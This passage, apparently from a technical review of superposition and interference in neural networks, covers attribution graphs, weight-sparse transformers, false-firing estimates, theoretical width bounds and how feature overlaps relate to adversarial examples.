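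To recover the pairs without running the network, the researchers ignored the signs of the first layer's weights and compared the 16 columns, each holding the weights from one input to all the hidden neurons. They matched each input with the one whose column was most closely correlated with its own. In tests on networks of several sizes, with ten random formulas for each setting, the method almost always recovered the whole formula if the network had seen enough training examples to learn it well.

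In what Adler and colleagues call feature channel coding, two variables that form a pair have positive weights to the same group of neurons, which is their code. In one trained network, the code for variables 3 and 11 consisted of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each of these neurons computes an approximate AND of the two variables. Variables 3 and 4 belong to different pairs, and their codes share only neurons 0 and 4. When only variables 3 and 4 are true, the output receives a positive signal from two neurons instead of six. Both variables also excite neuron 3, which has a negative weight to the output and cancels much of that signal.

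The method can recover the formula from the weights despite interference between neurons. The formula predicts the output but not which neurons activate. For example, neuron 4 responds about equally to variables 3 and 11, which make the formula true, and to variables 3 and 4, which do not. Someone who knows the formula would still have to add up neuron 4's inputs to find out whether it fires.

The test conditions were also favourable. Each variable had its own input, so the inputs were not in superposition, and the researchers knew in advance that the formula consisted of separate pairs. With 16 neurons for eight pairs, the network could have given each pair its own neuron. In other experiments with four-variable groups, training errors began to build up once the number of groups reached the number of hidden neurons. Adler and colleagues propose a way to extend the approach to deeper networks,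 but their results for those networks are preliminary.

### Starting from recorded activations

Attribution graphs, introduced for language models by Anthropic's circuit-tracing work, avoid the problem by running the network first. Researchers choose a prompt and record the attention pattern and which learned features are active. Holding these fixed makes the remaining calculation linear, so researchers can divide each active feature's input exactly into contributions from earlier features. The graph shows the largest contributions. A large misleading weight from an inactive feature contributes nothing, so it does not appear. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, avoiding interference weights was the original reason for studying one prompt at a time.

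In terms of the polytope lens, an attribution graph describes the linear map for the region that contains one input. It can explain false firings correctly. When features 2 and 5 of the pentagon are present, a graph would trace the feature-1 detector's activity back to unit 1 and then to equal contributions of 0.309 from those two features, which someone relying on the labels would miss.

The drawback is that the method now needs the activation pattern as an input. The graph shows why unit 1 fired, but finding out that it fired required running the network. The graph also doesn't show why the pair detector did not fire, because it includes only active units. It may also stop applying if the input changes slightly. With feature 1 alone at value 3, the graph would show contributions through units 1, 2 and 5, but below a value of about 1.13 it would show only the contribution through unit 1.

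Adler and colleagues similarly criticize circuits built from learned features for showing which features influence others on a specific input, but not how the features depend on one another across all inputs or what function the network computes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) adds that the original attribution graphs do not fully explain why the model attends to particular positions. These graphs hold attention fixed, so they leave out part of the calculation that a person would need to predict the network's behavior on a new input.

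### Networks with fewer terms to add

The most direct solution is to build networks whose sums have few terms. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. They removed parts of the network by fixing the activations there at their average values, which in effect replaces many of the terms in each sum with a constant. At equal performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models.

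One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Its four main components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used nine of them. That is about ten connections per component, few enough for a person to do the addition by hand.

Researchers correctly predicted a mistake by reasoning about another circuit. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averaged an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compared the average with a threshold. The researchers reasoned that a very long nested list would dilute the average until the model used only one bracket. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that people can predict a network's behavior by mental simulation when the network is simple enough, although the researchers had used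 task examples to find the circuit. The circuit's six channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace it from the weights alone.

A small circuit can also mislead. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with natural-language tasks. One task used sentences about two people of opposite genders, where the correct pronoun referred to the first person. A circuit can get these right by finding the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun, but that rule fails when both people have the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits failed in this way. The full model, however, gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, counting only "him" and "her". Someone who simulated one of those circuits would have mispredicted the model on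 those sentences.

Drori also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense task with over 95% accuracy, and nodes whose activity meant something different once the rest of the network was removed. A unit's state depends on the sum of all its inputs, so removing some of them can change what it does. These experiments set the removed activations to zero, and Drori thinks that using their average values instead might have given more faithful, though larger, circuits. The results reflect a fault in the pruning method and do not show that weight-sparse training fails.

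A short sum may still contain terms that nobody understands. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. They accepted a rule only if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered, on average, at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

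| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. Some may need a longer rule than the language model wrote. Knowing when a weight matters is also not enough to predict whether a unit fires, because that still depends on the other terms.

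Sparse models also take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, according to Gao and colleagues, who consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. Elhage and colleagues had expected removing superposition to have a large drawback.

To learn about existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside them, with maps called bridges that translate activations from one to the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of quotation mark type and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test with a different feature had a weaker effect. A person could reason about the sparse model and use the bridge to draw conclusions about the dense one, but they would again be simulating a different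 network. The two models have different active units, and the prediction is only as accurate as the match between them.

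## When sparse, independent inputs make interference negligible

Ignoring interference sometimes gives the right activation pattern. In the pentagon, it did so for about 95% of non-empty inputs when each feature was active 5% of the time. In a larger network, whether it does depends mainly on how many features are active at once relative to the number of dimensions they share.

### Alternating and simultaneous interference

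*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference between a pair of features. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is present and the other is absent, so the network has to avoid mistaking the first for the second. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present, and the network has to register both instead of, say, one at double strength.

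In the earlier example of two features with opposite directions in one dimension, each is present with probability p, independently of the other. Exactly one is present with probability 2p(1 − p), or roughly 2p if the features are rare. This alternating interference does no harm. Both are present with probability p², and this simultaneous interference makes both units miss their features.

If the features become ten times rarer, alternating interference becomes about ten times rarer too, but simultaneous interference becomes a hundred times rarer. The benefit of storing a feature falls only in proportion to p, so for rare features the benefit of sharing a dimension exceeds the harm. Shi and colleagues calculate that the average squared error for this pair is p if the network stores one feature and treats the other as always absent, and 2p² if it stores both. With p = 0.01, these errors are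 0.01 and 0.0002. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference largely determines whether toy networks use superposition, and that it is unimportant when features are rare and uncorrelated enough.

They expect interference to be a bigger problem for continuous features than for features that are either present or absent. A small value of a unit's own feature may produce the same input as a large value of an overlapping one. With all-or-nothing features, there can be a gap between the input from the unit's own feature and the input from overlapping ones, and a threshold set in that gap can separate them.

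The argument about pairs does not carry over directly to a network with many features. Suppose there are 100,000 features, each present on one input in 2,500. Any given pair occurs together on only about one input in six million. But an average input has 40 active features, and each interferes with every other unit whose direction overlaps its own, so every unit can still receive interference from dozens of features at once even though each feature is very rare.

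### Estimating the number of false firings

The overlap w_i·w_j is the coordinate of w_j along w_i. If the feature directions are random and independent, this coordinate has the same distribution as any other coordinate of w_j. The m squared coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/m. The overlap therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√m, which gives the typical overlap of 0.03 used earlier for m = 1,000.

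If k features are active with value 1, the interference at the unit of an absent feature is the sum of k such overlaps. About half are positive and half negative, so they partly cancel. The standard deviation of the sum is √(k/m), whereas k overlaps of typical size and the same sign would add up to k/√m. A sum of many small independent terms roughly follows a normal curve, so the chance that the unit fires falsely is about

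Q(θ√(m/k))

where Q(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. Multiplying this chance by the number of features gives the expected number of false firings, because nearly all features are absent.

The table applies the estimate to 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with θ = 0.5.

| Active features (k) | Standard deviation of interference | Chance that a given absent feature's unit fires | False firings per input |
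|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.12 | 1 in 45,000 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 1 in 160 | about 600 |

Going from 10 active features to 40 doubles the typical interference but multiplies the false firings by about 20,000. The threshold is five standard deviations away with 10 active features and two and a half with 40, and a normal curve falls off very quickly over that range.

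To find the width at which all the units of absent features are likely to stay silent, we can use the fact that Q(z) is smaller than e^(−z²/2) for positive z. The expected number of false firings is then less than d e^(−θ²m/(2k)), which is below 1 once

m > (2k/θ²) ln d

In the example, this comes to about 92 dimensions per active feature, or 920 for k = 10 and 3,700 for k = 40. At these widths, the expected number of false firings is actually about 0.08, because the inequality overstates Q. The required width depends much less on the total number of features than on the number active. With a million features instead of 100,000, the width for k = 10 rises only from 920 to about 1,100.

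In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) derives a version of this estimate that counts interference of either sign and tests it by simulation. The tests used 512 to 4,096 features, 64 to 512 dimensions and 2 to 24 active features, with 40,000 trials for each combination. When failures were rare, the estimate closely matched the measured failure rate, including when the coordinates of the directions came from differently shaped distributions. To keep sampling noise low, Vompa used only settings with at least 100 failures, so the tests cover failure rates down to 0.25% but not the far smaller ones that a single unit can have.

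Missed firings are much less common than false ones in these examples. With k = 40, the formula gives about 0.2 missed firings per input, against 600 false ones, because only 40 features are present and can be missed, while nearly 100,000 are absent and can fire falsely. It therefore helps to set the threshold above 0.5. With k = 20, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.65 reduces the expected number of false firings from 20 to 0.2 and raises the expected number of missed firings only to 0.1. The whole pattern is then right on about 70% of inputs. The higher threshold works because every present feature has value 1. A feature with value 0.6 would usually go undetected.

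Choosing better directions than random ones could not reduce the average interference by much. The average squared overlap among 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions is 0.001, and no set of that many directions can have an average below 0.00099, by the argument behind the Welch bound. Training can still determine which features overlap and whether the overlaps are positive or negative.

### What normalization changes

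Transformers usually rescale the hidden vector h before passing it to a layer. RMSNorm, a common method, scales h to length √m, apart from learned scaling factors. Vompa points out that this leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged, because both are multiplied by the same number. But if the threshold is fixed, rescaling changes which kind of error occurs.

Before rescaling, k active features with random directions give h a length of about √k. After rescaling, the interference at an absent feature's unit has a standard deviation of 1 for any k. The signal from a present feature is √(m/k), which is 10 for k = 10 and 5 for k = 40 when m = 1,000. A threshold of 5 therefore gives about 0.03 false firings per input in both cases. But with 40 active features, the signal only just reaches the threshold, so the network misses about half of them. Having too many active features therefore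 mainly causes missed features when h is rescaled, and false firings when it is not.

### Small average errors and wrong activation patterns

Whether interference is negligible depends on what someone wants to predict. With 20 active features, no rescaling and θ = 0.5, the unit for any one absent feature fires falsely on about one input in 5,000. But about 20 units fire falsely on each input, so about half of the active units belong to absent features. A prediction of the whole activation pattern that ignores interference is therefore almost never right.

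These false firings may still have little effect on the network's average loss. Most of the inputs that cause them barely exceed θ, so the ReLU outputs are small. The average output of a falsely active unit is about 0.035, compared with 0.5 for a unit whose feature is present. The sum of the squared false outputs is about 1% of the sum of the squared true ones, so false firings would add very little to a training loss based on squared error.

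The same false firings matter more with JumpReLU, which does not subtract the threshold. Each falsely active unit outputs at least 0.5, and the squared false outputs add up to more than a quarter of the squared true ones. With 40 active features, the squared false outputs add up to about 40% of the squared true ones even with ordinary ReLUs.

These figures apply to a single layer. Errors that are small in one layer can add up over several, unless the network corrects them in between.

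### The assumptions behind the estimate

The estimate depends on several assumptions about the inputs and the directions. The next table varies these assumptions one at a time in the example with ten active features, where the expected number of false firings is 0.03.

| Assumption | Example of a violation | False firings per input |
|---|---|---|
| Few features are active | 40 features are active | about 600 |
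| The number of active features is fixed | Each feature is active independently on one input in 10,000, so the number varies around 10 | 0.6 |
| Feature values are bounded | One of the ten features has value 10 | 6,500 |
| Directions are close to random | Every pair of directions overlaps by an extra 0.05 | 50,000 |
| Activity is independent of the overlaps | The ten active features belong to a group of 200 whose directions overlap by an extra 0.05 | 100 |
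| The hidden vector contains only the listed features | Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each pre-activation | 20 |
| Nobody used the weights to choose the input | Someone activates the ten features that overlap most with one unit | At least 1 |

When features are active independently, with an average of ten per input, false firings average about 0.6 over all inputs, twenty times the 0.03 for inputs with exactly ten active features. Most of these false firings come from the inputs that have 15 or 20 active features.

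Large values matter because a feature's contribution to the variance is proportional to its value squared. The k in the formula should therefore be the sum of the squared values. Nine features with value 1 and one with value 10 give a total of 109, so they interfere about as much as 109 features with value 1.

An extra overlap of 0.05 is harmless for a single pair of features. But if every pair has it, the overlaps no longer cancel by sign, and ten active features together add 0.5 to every other unit's input. This equals the threshold, so about half of the units fire falsely.

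A network can avoid this problem if its units do not have to read along the feature directions themselves. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) construct feature directions that are all nearly parallel but cause little interference, because the directions share a large component that the units' weights do not pick up. Interference depends on the overlap between one unit's weights and the directions of the other features, so large overlaps among the directions do not necessarily cause much interference. However, Garg and colleagues also prove that if the feature directions and weight vectors all have lengths close to 1 and the error is small, each unit must read nearly along its own feature's direction and different features must have nearly orthogonal directions.

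Activity may not be independent of the overlaps, and the estimate can then be too high or too low. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why features might share dimensions. Some features rarely occur together, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", so a network can reuse dimensions for them with little interference. Others are related, such as the days of the week, and the overlaps between their directions may represent those relationships. If most overlaps are of the first kind, the estimate of false firings is too high. If related features also tend to be active together, it may be too low.

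For the last row of the table, the ten largest overlaps with a typical unit add up to about 1.2. An input that contains exactly those ten features will switch on the unit even though the unit's own feature is absent. The estimate puts the chance of such an error at one in 3.5 million because it averages over active sets chosen without regard to the overlaps. Ten features can be chosen from 100,000 in about 3 × 10⁴³ ways, so even a very low failure rate leaves an enormous number of inputs on which some unit misfires.

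### Guarantees for every input

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be to keep the error within ε on every input with at most k active features. Their construction uses directions whose overlaps are all smaller than ε/k. If feature values are at most 1, the total interference is then below ε, by the kμ bound described earlier. Random directions meet this condition with high probability once the width m is a constant times k² log d / ε².

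In the example with 100,000 features and k = 10, an error limit of 0.5 requires overlaps below 0.05. The formula in the proof gives about 18,400 dimensions, compared with 920 for typical inputs. For k = 40, it gives about 295,000, nearly three times the 100,000 needed to give every feature its own dimension.

The difference comes from how the overlaps add up. On a typical input, k overlaps of size 1/√m partly cancel and give √(k/m), so m must grow in proportion to k to keep the interference fixed. On the worst input, all k overlaps have the same sign and give k/√m, so m must grow in proportion to k².

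A cleverer design cannot avoid most of this cost. Garg and colleagues prove that m must be at least a constant times

(k² / log k) log(d/k)

even if the units can read along any directions, provided that k is small enough compared with d. The proof starts from the table of connections between features and units, in which each unit's connection to its own feature is close to 1. As noted earlier, such a table has at most m independent rows. If m is too small, an earlier theorem by Noga Alon implies that any sufficiently large group of features must contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

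The next step is to show that many of these pairs involve the same unit. We can represent each feature as a point and draw a line between any two that interfere by more than ε/k. Every large group of points contains at least one line, so a theorem from graph theory implies that there must be many lines overall. Some unit therefore receives more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so an input with those k features active gives the unit more than ε of interference.

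The same lower limit applies to units with thresholds. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either 0 or 1 and allow each unit its own weights and threshold. Each unit only has to be on the correct side of its threshold, without reproducing the feature's value, but this does not significantly reduce the required width. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not help either, because neither can change which of two pre-activations is larger. If a unit's pre-activation is higher for an input without its feature than for one with it, no threshold can give the right result for both. The proof does not cover units that inhibit one another, as in explaining away.

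### Guarantees for typical inputs

Vompa considers one set of active features at a time, chosen without looking at the directions. If the directions are random and no value is larger than 1, the interference at every unit is at most ε in size with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

For 100,000 features, k = 10, ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, this gives about 1,350 dimensions. The proven guarantee is cautious. With 1,000 dimensions, it allows a failure probability of up to 75%, while the normal curve gives about 6% for interference of either sign.

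Vompa also states that all features can share one threshold if the largest reading of an absent feature is smaller than the smallest reading of a present one. With interference of at most ε, this holds if every present feature has a value larger than 2ε. Features with value 1 therefore need ε below 0.5, and features as weak as 0.4 need ε below 0.2. Reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.2 multiplies the required width by 6.25.

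The probability in this guarantee is over random choices of directions, whereas a trained network has one fixed set. But if the average failure rate is low, few sets can have a high one. For example, if 3% of randomly chosen inputs fail on average across sets of directions, at most one set in ten can fail on more than 30% of inputs. This bound may not apply to a trained network, because training need not produce directions that resemble a random set.

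Sparse optimization works for every input with at most k active features and needs a width of only about a constant times k log(d/k). Garg and colleagues describe this classical result as using a decoder that chooses, from all the sets of feature values that reproduce h exactly, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The decoder can use explaining away because it considers all the features together.

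| Method | Inputs covered | Sufficient width, up to a constant | Applies to thresholded units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights for each unit (Garg and colleagues) | Every input with at most k active features | k² log d | Yes, and the nearly matching lower limit also applies |
| Reading along random feature directions (Vompa) | Any one set of k active features, with high probability | k log d | Yes, if present features are strong enough |
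| Sparse optimization | Every input with at most k active features | k log(d/k) | No |

The guarantee for sparse optimization is about what a decoder can recover from h, so it does not help predict which ordinary units will fire.

### Evidence from language models

To apply the estimate to a language model, we would need to know how many features are active, how strongly, and how their directions overlap. Researchers usually study these questions with learned dictionaries, whose features may differ from the ones the model uses.

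Researchers often set the number of active features in these dictionaries instead of measuring k. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, used a dictionary of 65,536 features for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B and kept the 20 most active features on each token. Vompa kept at most 32 for Qwen3-4B. The estimate is very sensitive to this number. In the earlier example, an increase from 10 to 20 active features raises the number of false firings from 0.03 to 20.

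In Vompa's experiments on one layer of Qwen3-4B, the dictionary assigned very large values to a few features and much smaller values to the rest. The values in an image model were more even. A few strong features can contribute most of the variance, so counting active features could greatly understate the interference in a language model. Features with small values would also be harder to separate from interference.

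Miller and colleagues tested whether the directions in their dictionary could overlap less. They trained four versions, three with a penalty on squared overlaps. Overlaps were largest without the penalty and shrank steadily as it got stronger. The researchers conclude from this that features do not become orthogonal on their own. The comparison does not show whether the unpenalized features overlap more than random directions would.

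They then retrained part of Gemma around each dictionary, so that all information had to pass through it. Accuracy on school mathematics problems did not differ significantly between the versions. In one example, they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about "Aquaman" instead but still reached the correct answer. The experiment shows that a retrained model can work with less overlap, but not that the original model had little interference.

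Gurnee and colleagues found more direct evidence that many features in a language model can share neurons and still be distinguishable. They studied Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and looked for neurons that respond to any of 21 compound terms, such as "social security". The neurons they found for this term responded much less when only one of its two words was present. But they also responded to many unrelated phrases, some more strongly than to "social security". The summed outputs of three of these neurons almost perfectly separated "social security" from all other word combinations in the data.

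Phrases are especially well suited to sharing neurons. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two such phrases can never interfere at the same time. Phrases are also either present or absent, which makes it easier to set a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues found large input weights paired with large negative biases mainly in the early layers, as they expected if those layers use thresholds to separate many phrases. The result may not extend to features that vary continuously or occur together. It also does not show that the model itself adds up the three neurons the researchers chose.

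Shi and colleagues note that researchers have proposed superposition as an explanation of neural scaling laws, the regular ways in which a model's error falls as the model grows, and cite a 2025 paper by Liu and others. The estimate suggests one possible connection, since the average squared interference is k/m and doubling the width would therefore halve a loss proportional to it. False firings would fall much faster. For 100,000 features with 40 active and θ = 0.5, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces the false firings per input from about 600 to 20. Two models can therefore have fairly similar losses but very different numbers of false firings.

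## Inputs for which interference cannot be neglected

With ten active features in 1,000 dimensions, the unit for an absent feature fires falsely about once in 3.5 million inputs. That figure assumes features occur independently of one another and of the overlaps between their directions. In real text and images, many features occur together, and some are present most of the time. An attacker can also choose an input to exploit the overlaps.

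### Features that occur together

Suppose a unit has a threshold of 0.5 and its own feature is absent. Six other features each overlap that feature by 0.1 and have value 1 when present. Any five of them contribute 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, but all six contribute 0.6 and make the unit fire. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all six occur together on about one in a trillion inputs. If the six always occur together, the unit fires falsely on 1% of inputs.

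The average interference is 0.006 in both cases, and the variance is only six times larger when the features occur together. Someone who measured only the average and variance would have little warning that false firings had become ten billion times more frequent.

Weaker correlations also matter. Suppose the six features belong to a topic that comes up on 2% of inputs, and each is present on half of those inputs, independently of the others. Each feature still appears on 1% of all inputs. Any two occur together 50 times as often as they would if all six were independent across all inputs, but all six occur together once in 3,200 inputs, which is about 300 million times as often. Pairwise co-occurrence rates can therefore greatly understate how often larger groups of features occur together.

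Training can reduce this kind of interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small classifiers on data in which evidence for each class tended to appear with evidence for one other class. Training put the two directions in each pair at right angles and left the other angles unconstrained. But training reduces interference only for combinations of features that occur in the training data, and other inputs may combine the same features differently.

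### Features that are often present

A feature that is always on at a constant value adds the same amount to a unit's input every time. If it adds 0.2, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cancels its effect.

If a frequent feature is on for only half of the inputs, no single threshold cancels its interference. Suppose that it adds 0.2 to a unit's input when on, that ten other active features together add interference with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the unit's own feature adds 1 when present. With θ = 0.5 and the frequent feature on, the other features need to add only 0.3 to cause a false firing, which happens about once in 740 inputs. Raising θ to 0.7 fixes this, but the unit then misses its own feature about once in 740 times when the frequent feature is off. The best compromise is θ = 0.6, where false and missed firings each have a probability of about one in 63,000, averaged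 over inputs with the frequent feature on and off. Without the frequent feature, θ = 0.5 would give a probability of about one in 3.5 million for both.

A bias can cancel a feature's average contribution but not its variation around that average. For a feature that adds c when present and is present with probability p, the remaining variance is c²p(1 − p). The variance is zero when the feature is always on and largest when it is on half the time. In the example, that variance is 0.01, equal to the combined variance from the other ten features. Even an always-on feature is a risk if new inputs lack it, because the unit's threshold still allows for the missing 0.2.

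Networks may avoid superposing features that they use on every input. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, studied small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. They estimated the number of "effective features" from how evenly the activity in a sparse autoencoder was spread over its learned features. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activity, the number is

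F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Four equally active features give an effective feature count, F, of 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. As Bereska and colleagues narrowed the networks, F fell with the number of dimensions and performance eventually collapsed. The networks did not store more effective features than they had dimensions. The researchers think this is probably because these tasks lack sparse inputs.

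### When interference carries the signal

Prieto and colleagues show that interference from correlated features can supply much of the input that a unit needs to detect its own feature. In the cases discussed so far, this interference only caused errors.

The training data came from Wikipedia articles. Each input covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and marked each of 10,000 common words, excluding words such as "the" and "of", with a 1 if it appeared there and a 0 if it did not. The networks were trained on about 1.6 million of these inputs and resembled those in the earlier toy experiments, with one ReLU unit per word. The words have realistic correlations, unlike artificial features, and the researchers know exactly which words each input contains.

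The feature directions in these networks need not have length 1. Before the bias, unit i therefore receives

|w_i|² f_i + I_i

where |w_i| is the length of direction i and I_i is the interference. Suppose two words always appear together and share one dimension, with w_1 = w_2 = 0.71. When both are present, each unit receives 0.5 from its own word and 0.5 from the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. Half of the correct answer is interference.

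The same can happen with many features. If the d feature values vary in at most m independent ways, a network without ReLUs can reconstruct all of them exactly, and the interference at each unit is

I_i = (1 − |w_i|²) f_i

In the ideal case, the interference adds exactly what the unit's own feature leaves out, and it is zero when the feature is absent. Real text only approximates this case, so the interference is partly useful and partly error. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of the error.

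Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, favours this arrangement, in which correlated words share dimensions. The squared weights then total only m, the number of dimensions. A network that filters out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for each word it stores, so its squared weights total roughly the number of stored words. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total is 200 when correlated words share dimensions and up to 10,000 when the network filters out interference.

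In the trained network with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings had directions that clustered together. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. In a smaller test with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six or more, enough for one pair per dimension, it placed the features in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the interference.

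The word "Beatles" shows how much a unit can depend on interference. The network reconstructed the word very poorly when it was the only one in the input, but in real passages the network accounted for more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" appeared. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word. When related words appeared without it, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false firings.

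With invented numbers, such a unit might get 0.3 from its own word and 0.4 from related words, and have a threshold of 0.5:

| Own word | Related words | Unit's input | Does it fire? | Prediction without interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Present | Absent | 0.3 | No | No |
| Absent | Present | 0.4 | No | No |

Without the interference in the sum, we would predict that the unit never fires. The label "Beatles" would give better predictions, but we would still wrongly expect the unit to fire when the word appears in an unusual context. To predict the unit correctly, we have to treat the related words as part of what it detects. The loss test for interference weights would support this conclusion, since removing these connections would make the network perform worse.

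These results seem to conflict with those of Stevinson and colleagues, whose networks kept correlated features at right angles. The networks' different tasks may explain this. A classifier has to tell two classes apart even when evidence for both appears together, while a network that reconstructs text can tolerate some confusion between words that usually share a passage. The result also depends on how much of the data's variation lies in a few directions.

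Helpful interference does not replace filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a decoder without thresholds could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. They have no complete theory of when each method dominates, and lists of words are much simpler than what a language model represents. They also note that helpful interference depends on the correlations in the training data. If new inputs have different correlations, the interference matches the signal less well.

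### Inputs chosen to cause errors

An attacker can choose which features to activate regardless of their natural correlations. In the earlier example with 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the ten features that overlap most with a given unit together contribute about 1.25, more than 12 times the standard deviation for ten random features. Four of them are typically enough to exceed a threshold of 0.5.

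The attacker could instead spread a small change over many features. About 50,000 features overlap the unit positively, typically by about 0.03, and their squared overlaps add up to about 50. Raising each of these features by a hundredth of its overlap adds 0.5 to the unit's input, although the typical feature changes by only 0.0003. This assumes the attacker can adjust every feature separately, which is harder when they control only the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt.

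Adversarial examples are inputs changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that interference is a major cause. A negative bias suppresses interference only up to a certain total, and an attacker can coordinate many small contributions to exceed it. The wrong activations then become inputs to the next layer, where the attacker can again exploit overlaps between features.

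They add that compressed sensing, the theory behind sparse optimization, guarantees recovery only under random conditions. In fact, the guarantee discussed earlier covers every input with at most k active features. But an attack that slightly activates tens of thousands of features exceeds that limit, and the guarantee does not apply to ordinary thresholded units in any case.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism in a task where they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. Each input number was evidence for one class, and the correct class was the one with the most evidence in total. The network had to pass this evidence through fewer dimensions than there were classes. To make it mistake class a for class b, the most efficient change to the evidence for any class c is proportional to

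w_c·(w_b − w_a)

With orthogonal directions, the attacker can change only the evidence for classes a and b, and a change large enough to alter the network's answer also changes the correct answer. With overlapping directions, the attacker can also change the evidence for unrelated classes, which can be enough to change the network's answer.

The results matched this account closely. Attacks found by a standard search method pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated optimum, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Attacks also transferred between networks that arranged their directions similarly. When correlations in the data led separately trained networks to the same arrangement, 98% of attacks on one network worked on another, compared with 5% when the data were uncorrelated.

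The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the output and measured how an attack affected classes other than the original and the target. In a ten-class task, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well when the layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). The attacks also succeeded with ten dimensions, so they do not require large overlaps between classes. The researchers therefore claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of vulnerability.

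In classifiers without a narrow layer, increasing weight decay had a similar effect. The number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay can therefore encourage helpful interference on ordinary inputs while giving attackers more interference to exploit.

### Does making a network robust reduce superposition?

If adversarial attacks exploit interference, networks that resist these attacks might have less superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more vulnerable as the number of features per dimension rose. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are other good explanations.

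Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with stronger attacks. They also tested the reverse direction by training networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions on data that included attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. At a given sparsity, adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension.

Vulnerability depended on how the features were arranged as well as on the amount of superposition. It dropped sharply when the features formed opposite pairs, even though the networks still stored more features than dimensions. A likely reason is that a unit in such a pair receives interference from only one other feature, and that interference is negative, so an attacker cannot combine many small positive contributions to switch the unit on.

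Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network stops storing features that are easy to attack. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with values 30 times smaller. Under adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. Under ordinary training, it dropped none at the two highest levels. This was an easy test of the theory, because the attacks could change an input by a tenth of its average length, which in this data was more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take. The attacker could therefore erase or imitate any weak feature.

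Studies of real networks disagree. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that differed in robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if the features overlap just as much.

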